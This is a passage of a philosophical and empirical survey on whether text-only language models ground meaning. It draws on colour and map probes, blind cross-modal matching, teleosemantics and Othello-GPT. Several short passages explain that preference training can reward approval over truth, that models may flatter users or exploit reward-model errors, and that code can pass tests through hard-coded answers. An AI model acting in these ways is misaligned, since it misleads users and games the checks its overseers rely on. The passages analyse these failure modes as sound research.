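CIELAB is a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared this space with the vectors of three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. They located each colour word in CIELAB using the names that 51 English speakers had given to 330 colour samples. To get a vector for each word, they put the word into several hundred simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and averaged the model's activations.

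For the 18 most common colour words, BERT's average τ across its layers was 0.19. Its best layer reached 0.24, which means that layer's vectors agreed with the colour space on about 62% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours, the correlations were no longer statistically significant. The agreement came mostly from broad groups of colours. BERT's vectors put "violet" near "purple" and "pink" and far from "olive" and "black", but the models didn't consistently get the order within a group right.

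So the match is real but modest, and it also appears without a large language model. FastText, an older program that gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.23, and vectors made from counts of neighbouring words scored between 0.11 and 0.17.

Abdou and colleagues also tried linear alignment. With BERT's vectors, the share of the variation in colour that it explained was 0.76 higher than after shuffling. Despite the larger number, this is weaker evidence than the τ of 0.24. The researchers gave each colour sample a vector by averaging the vectors of the words people had used for it. If 40 people called a sample "blue" and 11 called it "purple", its vector was a mix of the two words' vectors in those proportions. Much about the colour can be inferred from the proportions alone, so the alignment could have succeeded even with arbitrary word vectors. Shuffling the colours doesn't rule this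 out, because it also breaks the link between colours and names. This may be why the simple word counts did nearly as well, at 0.70 to 0.72.

### Rotated worlds

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a text-only model could use such a structure. They gave GPT-3 and four smaller GPT-2 models labelled examples in the prompt instead of training them further. In the colour task, the prompt listed about 60 colour names with their RGB codes, which specify amounts of red, green and blue light. Most of the colours came from one region, such as the reds, and the model then had to name colours from other regions, such as navy blue, from their codes. In the compass task, the prompt showed grids of zeros containing a single 1, labelled "north" or "east", for example, according to the 1's position. The model then had to label grids whose 1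 lay to the south or west.

GPT-3 might have memorised tables of colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also used rotated worlds, which keep the relations among the words but change what each word applies to. If "north" now labels grids with the 1 on the right, then "south" should label grids with the 1 on the left. In a third condition they assigned the words at random, so that the relations were no help. These are the percentages of GPT-3's first answers that were correct for words it had no examples of:

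| Task | Real world | Rotated | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, top and so on | 28% | 27% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% |

GPT-3 did about as well in the rotated worlds as in the real one, and much worse when the words were random. The smaller models did little better than guessing. As *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues, success in a rotated world would be very hard to explain if the model used a look-up table. A process of elimination, in which the model gives new grids the words it hasn't seen yet, doesn't explain it either, since that would work equally well with random words.

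The scores were low, although the marking was generous ("red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red"). The errors were often near misses, such as "wine" for dark red.

The rotated worlds also illustrate the permutation argument. The relations among direction words fit a rotated compass as well as the real one, and the examples in the prompt determine which one applies. So the experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned a structure that a few examples could connect to a world, but it doesn't show whether "north" was connected to anything before the examples were given. Even the worlds in the examples were grids and colour codes written out as text.

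### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether language models encode where places are. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama 2 models that had only been pre-trained on text, then fitted a linear probe, a linear map from the activations to each place's latitude and longitude. On places not used for fitting, the probe of the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in position. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% within New York City, where many of the places were obscure. Similar probes accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died and 89% in when songs, films and books came out.

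Such a high score doesn't prove that the model has a map, because the probe could have learned the geography from its own training examples. The model's activations might only indicate which country a place is in. If they mark Lyon as French, a probe that has learned where France is could put Lyon in the middle of France.

To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one whole country at a time when fitting the probe. For each place, they measured the error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to the correct location than the place itself. The error was normally 7% and rose to 16% when the place's country was left out, compared with 50% for random guesses. The probe tended to put a left-out country in roughly the right direction but the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents positions, because the model might have other groupings,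 such as regions that cross borders, that help the probe in the same way.

### Human judgements of similarity

Most concepts have no equivalent of latitude and longitude to compare the vectors with, but researchers can compare them with people's judgements. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, gave Llama 3 70B descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it name the concept each one described. With 24 worked examples in the prompt, it gave the exact word expected 89% of the time for a large set of everyday objects. The researchers used its activations after each description as the vector for that concept.

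The similarities between these vectors correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are, compared with 0.46 for fastText. In another data set, people looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. Llama's vectors predicted their choice 52% of the time, fastText's 43%, and another older set of vectors 50%. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The result with pictures is better evidence about the world, because people who rate pairs of words may rely partly on the same patterns of language that the model learned. The newer model's advantage was also smaller with pictures than with word pairs.

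Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis to compare models with one another. Models whose concepts had a structure more like Llama 3 70B's did better on a range of language and reasoning tasks, with a correlation of 0.83. This doesn't show that the structure improves performance, since larger models tend to score higher on both measures.

### Matching without labelled pairs

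In the comparisons with colours, maps and human judgements, someone had to specify which vector went with which item. In Bender and Koller's photo test, a learner isn't given these pairings, so it would have to rely on the relations among concepts being asymmetric enough that only one matching fits well.

Anders Søgaard, who also worked on the colour study, has answered the octopus argument along these lines. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), he argues that reference is probably learnable from raw text because higher-order patterns of co-occurrence are stable across languages and kinds of data. For example, "coconut" and "mango" might occur in similar contexts in both English and Thai, and pictures of the two fruits might also be alike. The octopus could then try to match the pattern among its words to the pattern among the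 things on the island, but only after seeing the island.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* that programs that translate words by aligning vectors from two languages have typically relied on overlap between the two vocabularies. They attempted a harder task with encoders, models that turn a whole passage into one vector. Different encoders usually give the same passage completely different vectors.

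The researchers trained a network to translate between the vectors of two encoders. They used one encoder's vectors for a million passages and the other's for a million different passages, so the network never received the same passage in both forms. Training rewarded it for producing vectors that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones, recovering the original vector after translating there and back, and keeping the vectors of similar passages similar.

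To test the method, they translated the vectors of new passages and checked whether each result was closest to the correct vector among 8,192 candidates. For pairs of encoders built on different underlying models, it was closest in 82% to 100% of cases. On medical records, which differ a lot from the Wikipedia material the method had learned from, the success rate for such pairs fell to between 1% and 60%. The method also did worse with CLIP, a model that had learned from both images and text. Success rates ranged from close to zero to 72%, even though the researchers used only CLIP's vectors for text.

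This is strong evidence that models trained on different texts arrive at similar structures, although, like word translation, it only matches text to text.

*It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers, 2025) tried to match categories of photos to words by comparing distances, as in the village example. For the village, if we square the difference between the two distances in each row of the table and add up the results, the correct assignment gives 2.5. The next best of the 24 assignments, which swaps the school and the pub, gives 3.9. So someone who had the map and the vectors but no labels could get all four buildings right by choosing the assignment with the smallest total.

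Schnaus and colleagues did this with ten categories, including cats, dogs and aeroplanes, which allow 3,628,800 assignments. A random assignment gets one category in ten right on average. Most of the 32 vision models they tried did better. The best results came from DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or text. It reached 80% on one set of photos with one text encoder, and 100% on a second set with another.

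The researchers still used human labels to sort the photos into categories before averaging the vectors. When a program sorted the photos by itself, the best combination put 51% of them in the correct category.

Schnaus and colleagues also matched larger sets, and their method was accurate on some with nearly 40 categories. But they had used the correct pairing to choose categories that would match well, so these results don't show what a learner could do without that knowledge. Accuracy fell as they added more categories, and finding the best assignment soon required too much computation.

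Some of the agreement may also come from fairly superficial features of the images. Even raw pixel values aligned slightly with the words, perhaps because photos of different animals often share a green background.

Bender and Koller asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Answering that requires counting dogs and recognising an action, which is far more than matching ten categories. But the result is evidence against the idea that unpaired text and photos contain nothing to link them, because the shapes of the two structures were enough to match a few broad categories.

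### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that matches of this kind will keep improving. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that neural networks converge on a shared model of reality as they grow and learn from more data, whether the data are text, images or sound. The name comes from Plato's cave, where people see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues treat text and images as different shadows of the same world.

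Their evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia images with captions. For each image, they found its ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and the ten nearest neighbours of its caption according to a language model. The score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common. More capable language models scored higher.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with many more images. The overlap between DINOv2 and a language model with three billion parameters was 13.5% among 1,024 images, where chance would give about 1%, and 0.8% among 15 million images. The lower figure is still far above chance, which is almost zero for so many images, but the overlap between models of the same kind did not fall like this. Koepke and colleagues also found that the improvement with more capable language models levels off for recent ones.

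They explain the fall with an example about cars. In a small collection, both models may pick the only other car as the nearest neighbour. In a large one, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices don't match even though both are sensible.

The test gets much stricter as the collection grows, because ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,024 items but the nearest 0.00007% of 15 million. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) therefore argues that the fall in agreement is at least partly an effect of scale. When Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% in every collection, agreement stayed stable. But these structures agree only on broad categories, whereas identical structures would agree at every scale.

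In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that making a network deeper or wider can raise its similarity scores even if its vectors haven't become more like another network's. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores after shuffling, the apparent convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. The overlap between nearest neighbours remained, although the distances to those neighbours didn't match across models.

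Koepke and colleagues think this remaining agreement may be the same coarse overlap they found, since the ten nearest neighbours among a thousand images mostly reflect broad categories. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures of local and overall similarity compare different things, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

Agreement on broad categories but not on details would fit the other experiments too. BERT's vectors reproduced the main groups of colours but not the order within them, and blind matching worked best when there were a few very different categories.

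### Did the text already describe the map?

People have written a lot about colours and places. Wikipedia gives the coordinates of cities, and many web pages list colour codes. A model with an accurate map of either may therefore only have compiled what people had already written down.

Patterns in ordinary writing carry some of the same information. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) discusses evidence that counts of how often words occur together are enough to recover some properties of maps. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered the rough relative positions of a few hundred well-known cities from text.

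In the colour study, the match between word vectors and the colour space didn't seem to come mainly from explicit statements like "the banana is yellow". Colour words that often appeared in such sentences matched no better than the rest. Words that described a wider variety of things matched better, and words that often occurred in set phrases such as "Red Army" matched worse. This evidence is limited because the study covered only 18 colour words.

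If the text did describe the map, that would be a good reason not to say a model discovered geography for itself. But it wouldn't support Bender and Koller's argument that form carries too little information for a learner to work out meaning, because the text would contain a lot of information about the world's structure. They could still answer that a map of how place names relate to one another isn't meaning until something connects the names to places.

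Researchers could test how much of the map a model can reconstruct from text that doesn't describe it explicitly. They would remove every sentence that gives a coordinate, distance or direction, train a new model on the remaining text, and repeat the probe.

### Does the match do anything in the model?

Suppose a sorting office arranges its pigeonholes like a map of the town, but the sorter reads only the numbers on them. A visitor could work out from the arrangement which streets are neighbours, but if someone moved the pigeonholes around, every letter would still reach the right street. The arrangement would affect the sorting only if the sorter used it, for instance by trying the neighbouring pigeonholes when an address was smudged.

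Representational similarity analysis, linear alignment and blind matching all put researchers in the visitor's position. In blind matching, a separate program uses the structure of the models' vectors.

Patel and Pavlick's experiment is better evidence that a model uses the relations among words. GPT-3 had to label grids and colour codes for which it had no examples, in worlds where memorised answers would have been wrong. It is hard to see how it could have done this without using those relations.

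Gurnee and Tegmark tested more directly whether the model uses this information, by intervening on single neurons in the smallest Llama 2 model. They gave it prompts saying that a famous song, film or book "was written in 19", so the next token would indicate the decade. Setting one date-sensitive neuron to different values changed the decade the model predicted. When they switched off a location-sensitive neuron, the model got worse at predicting "Europe" in a passage describing Mount Etna as one of the continent's tallest active volcanoes.

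So the model uses some information about dates and places. But a neuron that distinguishes Europe from elsewhere needn't be part of a map, and these interventions don't show that the model uses the layout as a whole. To test that, researchers could change the activations for "Leeds" until the probe placed the city near Southampton, then ask the model how far Leeds is from London, which towns are nearby and how long the train to Edinburgh takes. If the model relies on its map, all these answers should change to fit the new location.

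## Function acquired in training: human feedback and next-token prediction

Suppose researchers found that a model relies on an internal map of Britain whenever it answers questions about Leeds. A good fit with the real Britain isn't enough to make that map correct, because a pattern can fit many things it isn't about. Teleosemantics is a family of theories on which a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. Coelho Mollo and Millière use these theories to argue that training can give a language model's internal states content.

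### The frog and the pellet

When a fly crosses a frog's field of view, certain cells in the frog's visual system fire and its tongue shoots out. The firing carries information about flies because flies usually cause it, just as smoke carries information about fire. Frogs whose cells fired at flies ate more and left more offspring, so the cells spread because they carried this information and the frogs used it to catch food. This history gives the cells a function. Similarly, the function of the heart is to pump blood, because pumping kept the ancestors of today's animals alive. Hearts also thump, but thumping isn't their function because it didn't help those ancestors survive.

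Having a function makes error possible. If someone flicks a small pellet past the frog, the cells fire and the tongue shoots out, but the frog gets no food. The cells have failed to do what evolution selected them to do, so they have misrepresented the pellet.

The philosophers Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have developed different versions of this theory. On Millikan's version, the cells represent food, since frogs survived by eating. On Neander's, they represent something small, dark and moving, since that is what they respond to, so they don't misrepresent the pellet. Shea's version allows learning to create functions within a single lifetime, which makes it easier to apply to language models.

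Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think a scientific theory of content has to settle puzzles like the one about the frog. But versions of that puzzle matter in practice for language models. For instance, training might select a state because it tracks the truth or because it tracks what people believe.

### Two conditions

In the version of their paper published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for referential grounding:

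1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long causal chain.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

The system also has to use the information. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but the tree does nothing with it.

They think language models easily meet the first condition, because people who deal with the world wrote the training text. The models' connection to the world is indirect, but most people's connection to enriched uranium is also indirect.

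The second condition is harder to meet. A model's proximate function, the task that training sets directly, is to predict the next token, and success depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, which it fulfils by predicting tokens, such as describing a real situation correctly. Similarly, a muscle in the frog's tongue has the proximate function of contracting and the ultimate function of helping to catch flies. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that post-training creates ultimate functions that involve the world and, more tentatively, that pre-training sometimes does too.

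### What preference training selects

The argument from post-training is easiest to follow with direct preference optimisation, a common method of preference alignment. Each example consists of a prompt *x*, an answer $y_w$ that a rater preferred and an answer $y_l$ that the rater rejected. The algorithm keeps a frozen copy of the model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and adjusts the model itself, $\pi_\theta$, to reduce this penalty:

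$$L = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, and β is a positive number that developers choose. If $r_w$ is the preferred answer's new probability divided by its old one, and $r_l$ is the same ratio for the rejected answer, the formula simplifies to

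$$L = \ln\left(1 + \left(\frac{r_l}{r_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the rater prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney". With β = 1, training might change the numbers like this:

| | Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.3 | 0.6 | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| After | 0.6 | 0.2 | ln(7/6) ≈ 0.15 |

"Canberra" has become twice as probable and "Sydney" a third as probable, so $r_l/r_w$ is 1/6. With the penalty already this small, moving the model further from the frozen copy would reduce it little. With β = 0.1, the same change would reduce the penalty only to 0.61, so training would keep raising the probability of "Canberra" relative to "Sydney".

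The formula has no term for Australia or for truth, so truth can affect the result only through the rater's choice. A model could satisfy this one pair by learning to print "Canberra", but the training data contain many pairs. Suppose pre-training has left the model with one state that carries information about which city is a country's capital, and another that carries information about which city people mention most. The two states favour different answers for Australia, Canada and Turkey. If training strengthens the first state's influence on questions about capitals, the penalty falls for all three countries at once. The state then has this influence because it carries information about capitals, as the second condition requires.

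In Coelho Mollo and Millière's example, judges rank answers only by how much truth and falsehood they contain. The states of a model trained this way would have content because of what training selected them to do, even if, like the frog's cells, they sometimes failed to do it.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" could determine whether a model has content, since pre-training produces most of what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since a simple animal can have states with content, which a complicated machine might lack. This is a good reply. In the example about capitals, post-training only had to give an existing state a role that depended on the state being right.

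### Truth or approval?

Raters reward answers that seem true to them, whether or not they are true, and they may also like confident or flattering answers. So perhaps training selects states that track approval rather than truth.

Suppose raters judge 1,000 pairs of answers to factual questions and prefer the true answer in 900 of them. If the other 100 judgements are random slips, no state can predict them, so no state can do better than one that tracks the truth. But suppose all 100 come from a shared misconception, such as the belief that Vikings wore horned helmets. A state that tracks what the raters believe would fit all 1,000 judgements, and training would favour it over one that tracks the truth. Such a state may well be available, because pre-training text contains plenty of evidence about what people believe.

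The argument from post-training therefore works well for subjects where raters know the answers or can look them up, and badly where they share a mistake. Another common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second network to predict the raters' judgements and then trains the language model to score well with that network. As a result, the language model may also learn to exploit the second network's errors.

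Researchers could investigate what training selected in a particular model by asking it questions whose true answer differs from the one people would approve of. For example, they could ask whether Viking helmets had horns, find the internal state that influences the answer, and check whether that state follows the archaeological evidence or the popular belief. They could also have a user insist on something false. Chatbots sometimes agree with a user's mistakes, which suggests that training has selected partly for approval. But a model could have one state that tracks the truth and another that tracks what the user wants to hear, with the second sometimes overriding the first. A flattering answer therefore wouldn't show that the model lacked the first state.

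Training on checked outcomes doesn't need a rater to judge each answer. For example, a model might have to write a function that returns the larger of two numbers, which a program then tests on (3, 8) and (5, 2). But incorrect code can pass these tests too. A function that returns 8 whenever the first number is 3, and 5 otherwise, would pass both without comparing anything. Such tricks get harder as developers add tests that the model can't predict, and proof checkers are stricter still.

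These are some of the clearest cases in which training selects for being right rather than for pleasing someone. But they concern programs and mathematics, so a model might gain states about sorting or prime numbers this way, but not about coconuts. Robots that learn from whether their actions succeed are more like the frog.

### What predicting text could select

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pre-training, even without human raters, favours states that track what the text is about, at least in some domains. Descriptions far outnumber the situations they describe, so a model that tracks the situation can predict many descriptions with fewer parameters than one that memorises them. They support this with a mathematical result that predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it well, and they suggest that the best way to compress text about a structured domain is to represent the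 causes behind it.

They add that a prompt can set a temporary task, as when Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 colour names with their codes. They suggest that the examples in the prompt select useful patterns of activation while the model is running. This is a very loose sense of selection, since the parameters don't change and nothing lasts beyond the conversation.

Their main evidence comes from a board game. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, starting with two black and two white discs in the centre. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Suppose Black opens with C5 and White answers with C4. With letters for rows and numbers for columns, the middle of the board now looks like this:

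```
     3  4  5  6
B    .  .  .  .
C    .  W  B  .
D    .  W  B  .
E    .  W  B  .
F    .  .  .  .
```

The record of this game is just "C5 C4". It doesn't include D4 or D5, although the discs on both squares have changed colour. To work out that Black can now play B3, C3, D3, E3 or F3, someone with only the record has to know about those changes.

### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT only to predict the next move in records like this one. The model never received the rules or a picture of the board. Each square was an arbitrary token, so the model started with no information that C4 is next to C5.

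One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 championship games. Li and colleagues checked how often each version's most probable next move was illegal. They also trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. These are the error rates, using the best layer for each probe:

| Version | Illegal moves | Linear probe | Two-layer probe |
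|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Memorisation doesn't explain the low rate of illegal moves. When the researchers removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, the rate rose only to 0.02%.

The probe results were harder to interpret, because only the more powerful probe did well. As *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, that probe might have computed the board from other information in the activations. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives a simpler explanation. The model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), so the same activation means "black" on one turn and "white" on the next, which a linear probe for colours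 can't decode. Linear probes trained on "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy.

A probe could also get many squares right even if the model had computed little, because the record already shows which squares have discs and who played them. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, recommends comparing any probe score with how well simple features of the input predict the same thing. Other models give results similar to Othello-GPT's. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on the game and concluded that they all learned the layout of the board.

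To find out whether the model uses this information, both teams changed the activations. In the position above, suppose they make the probe read D5 as white instead of black. On the altered board, Black's only legal moves are C3 and E3. The researchers would then compare the model's two most probable moves with these two, and count each wrong inclusion and each omission as an error. If the model's top two were C3 and D3, for instance, that would be two errors. Here are the average numbers of errors over 1,000 positions of each kind:

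| Change | Without the intervention | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a disc's colour (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| The same, in positions no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Changing a disc's colour by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Removing a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row is especially strong evidence because no legal game leads to such a position, so the model can't have been looking up what usually follows it.

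The discs that influence each version's predictions also fit what it learned to do. Li and colleagues found that the predictions of the version trained on random games depended almost entirely on the discs that made a move legal. Those of the version trained on championship games also depended on many other discs, as we would expect if it had learned from players who were trying to win.

So Othello-GPT has states that carry information about the board position and influence its predictions. Training plausibly kept these states because they helped to predict legal moves. If so, they meet Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions, provided that a position in Othello counts as something in the world.

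### Did it learn the rules or a collection of shortcuts?

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account of the model, in which it first updates its representation of the board and then uses that to find the legal moves. However, Nanda and colleagues found that from about move 30 the model often settles on the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its representation of the whole board becomes correct. Late in the game most empty squares are legal, so a simpler rule might be enough. Changing the board representation in late positions still altered the predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average instead of 1.99, which shows that the model still uses the board at this stage.

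Other researchers have concluded that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local rules, each covering a small part of the board. The model could still represent the board, because how a system works out a state is a separate question from what that state represents. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't replay the game one move at a time and has to do much of the computation in parallel. Cells in the visual cortex also each respond to a small part of what we see, and nobody takes this to show that we don't see whole objects.

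Local rules would still be a problem if they failed in unfamiliar situations. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves rises during the game, reaching 7.1% near the end. They also describe earlier work by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, in which the version trained on championship games would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. That version also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones. The version trained on random games treated matching boards alike. So how well a model tracks the board depends heavily on its training data, and a good probe score doesn't guarantee that it will handle unusual games.

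Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether models like these use the board when they learn something new. They gave each board position a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model further on a small number of labelled games, and looked at how it labelled other games. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer (the type of network used in Othello-GPT) scored about 0.70, whether or not it had first learned to predict Othello moves. Learning to predict moves first did help some other types of network, and raised the score of an older, recurrent design from 0.23 to 0.63.

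Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping positions that allow the same next moves, and their tests supported this. When they trained models to write out the whole board, the models often got it wrong in ways that didn't affect which moves were legal.

They found something similar with planets. A transformer learned to predict orbits almost perfectly, so they trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. It did this badly, and the formula that best fitted its predictions was nonsensical and different for each sample of solar systems. Like Kepler, the model predicted orbits very well without Newton's law of gravitation. This counts against the general claim that efficient prediction leads a model to represent the causes behind its data.

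The labelling test is demanding, since it measures what a model learns from a few arbitrary examples, not what it uses to play, and it doesn't overturn the results of the interventions. The two findings are consistent if training selects only for the distinctions that prediction requires. A state in such a model might represent "a position where these five moves are legal", which people have no ordinary word for. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that the contents of a model's states may be partly or wholly "alien", and this would be a mild example.

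### A board or a string of moves?

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a convention maps each token to a square. The tokens and the rules of Othello together determine the position, so a sceptic can say that Othello-GPT's states represent a complicated property of the token string. For the random games, there may be nothing else to represent, because a program generated them and nobody played them on a physical board.

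Because the game is symmetric, swapping the rows and columns, so that C5 becomes E3 and D6 becomes F4, leaves the starting position the same and turns every legal game into another legal game. The random games would therefore look the same overall if "C5" named the square we call E3. Turning the board upside down has the same effect. The model can learn from training which squares are neighbours, but not which of these arrangements is the right one. This is a real case of the swap between the bear and the coconut. Only the causal history, in which a program used "C5" for one particular square, can determine which square the model's state is about.

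Championship games were played by people on real boards. Suppose a player puts a disc on C4 but the person keeping the record writes C6. The record now describes a different position from the one on the table. The later moves are legal on the table, but some may be impossible in the recorded position. A model that could use those moves to detect the mistake would predict the rest of the game better than one that treated the record as correct.

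Researchers could test this by training a model on records that occasionally contain such mistakes, then comparing its internal board with both the actual position on the table and the position implied by the record. If the internal board came to match the table, it would be much harder to argue that the model represents only strings. If it kept following the faulty record, the sceptic's description would fit better. Either result would be more informative than another high probe score on perfect records, where the two positions always match.

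Ordinary text is full of mistakes like this, and other texts often reveal them. If a newspaper gives the wrong year for an earthquake, a model that tracks the earthquake will predict the other reports better than one that tracks that article. This suggests how pre-training could select for states about events and not just sentences. But most subjects have no fixed rules to expose errors, and Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that pre-training selects for such states in limited domains.

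### Identical models with different histories

Teleosemantics makes content depend on history, so two identical systems can differ in content. The classic example is a swampman, a perfect copy of a person formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two versions of this example for language models.

In the Swamp LLM thought experiment, one model is trained normally. A second model is given random parameters that happen to match the first model's trained parameters exactly. The two would give the same answers, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the second has no referential grounding, because no process selected its states for any function. They add that even brief further training would begin to give it functions.

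In Lucky Pre-Training, the second model is pre-trained, and by chance this alone gives it the same parameters that the first model reached only after post-training. On their view, the second model has whatever grounding pre-training can provide. But if a state in the first model got its content from the raters' preference for true answers, the same state in the second model would lack that content.

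Many people will find this hard to accept, because the missing content makes no difference to anything the second model does. If someone asks both models for the capital of Australia, the same calculation produces "Canberra" in each. A defender can answer that the same is true of functions in general. A lump of tissue that formed by chance might pump blood well, but it wouldn't be *for* pumping blood, so it couldn't malfunction. Content explains why a model has states that work, and what counts as a failure when they don't.

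That answer is consistent but, as with externalism about reference, it means we can't tell whether a model's states have content by examining the model alone. We also need to know what its training rewarded.

### Is the link to the world only inherited?

Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (the journal issue is dated 2023, though the article cites work from 2026) accepts that training selects among a model's states, but objects that it selects for the wrong thing. A frog that misjudges the world goes hungry, whereas a language model only has to produce text that human raters approve of, so its connection to the world is derived from theirs.

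A trained response can have content even when someone else sets the standard for success. A sniffer dog, for example, has no use for explosives and learns to find them for treats from its handler. Whether it has succeeded depends on what the handler wants, but its response still seems to be about the smell of explosives, and it makes a mistake if it sits down beside a bag of soap.

But the dog does smell the explosives, which leads to Cojocariu's better argument. The fly controls the frog's cells from moment to moment, and the cells stop responding when it goes away. Fires are among the remote causes of a model's parameters, but no fire affects them now. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes because going outside without a suit would kill them, but the model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air.

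This example shows how unreliable a model can be when the world changes, but it is less clear that it shows a lack of content. The advice is terrible because it is about going outside. If the model's states were only about patterns in text from Earth, they would still be accurate. A person who slept through the journey and woke up thinking they were on Earth might give the same advice, and we would say they had a false belief. The settlers can also tell the model where they are, which will affect its states during the conversation, though only through words.

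Cojocariu is right that the frog's cells and a model's states have very different connections to the world. Our thoughts about Napoleon don't change from moment to moment with anything Napoleon does, so content can't always require that kind of connection. But people have it with many other things, while a text-only model has it only with text. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière call the models' complete dependence on people a substantial difference from the biological case. Whether this rules out content depends on whether a system needs some direct connections before it can have indirect ones, as Harnad thinks. The standard examples in teleosemantics don't settle this, because they are animals that already have direct connections.

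Cojocariu goes further, holding that organisms achieve grounding through experience and that no test carried out in language could detect it. If he is right, the experiments on Othello-GPT and on post-training cannot settle whether language models have grounding, but neither can any experiment a critic might propose.

### Would a thermostat qualify?

In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that people also tune the internal states of simple controllers to guide successful behaviour. In some thermostats, for example, a metal strip bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The strip carries information about temperature, the device uses that information, and the manufacturer chose the strip for this reason. The strip can even give a wrong reading if someone puts a lamp next to it. So the thermostat seems to meet both conditions.

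One possible reply is that the strip has a function only because its designer intended it to, whereas a language model learns its states. But people also choose what a model learns from and what its training rewards, so this difference is hard to make precise. It would also be strange if a thermostat gained content merely because its manufacturer had found the right strip by automated trial and error.

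It seems better to accept that the strip represents the temperature in a very modest sense, though this doesn't imply that a thermostat understands heat. Meeting the two conditions is therefore a smaller achievement than people may have in mind when they ask whether a model's words mean anything.

Still, content explains much more in Othello-GPT than in a thermostat, which follows such a simple rule that talk of representation adds nothing. Othello-GPT's state for D5 affects whether B3, D3 and F3 are legal in the position after "C5 C4", and it affects other moves in other positions. If we take the state to represent the disc on D5, we can predict all these effects, including what happens when researchers change the state to represent a position that no legal game could reach.

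## Perception and action: do images or a body supply grounding?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's two conditions for content, information about the world and selection for carrying it, don't mention eyes or hands. Harnad's solution starts from the senses instead, and many people feel that something which has never seen, touched or moved anything can't mean much by its words. That feeling mixes at least three claims:

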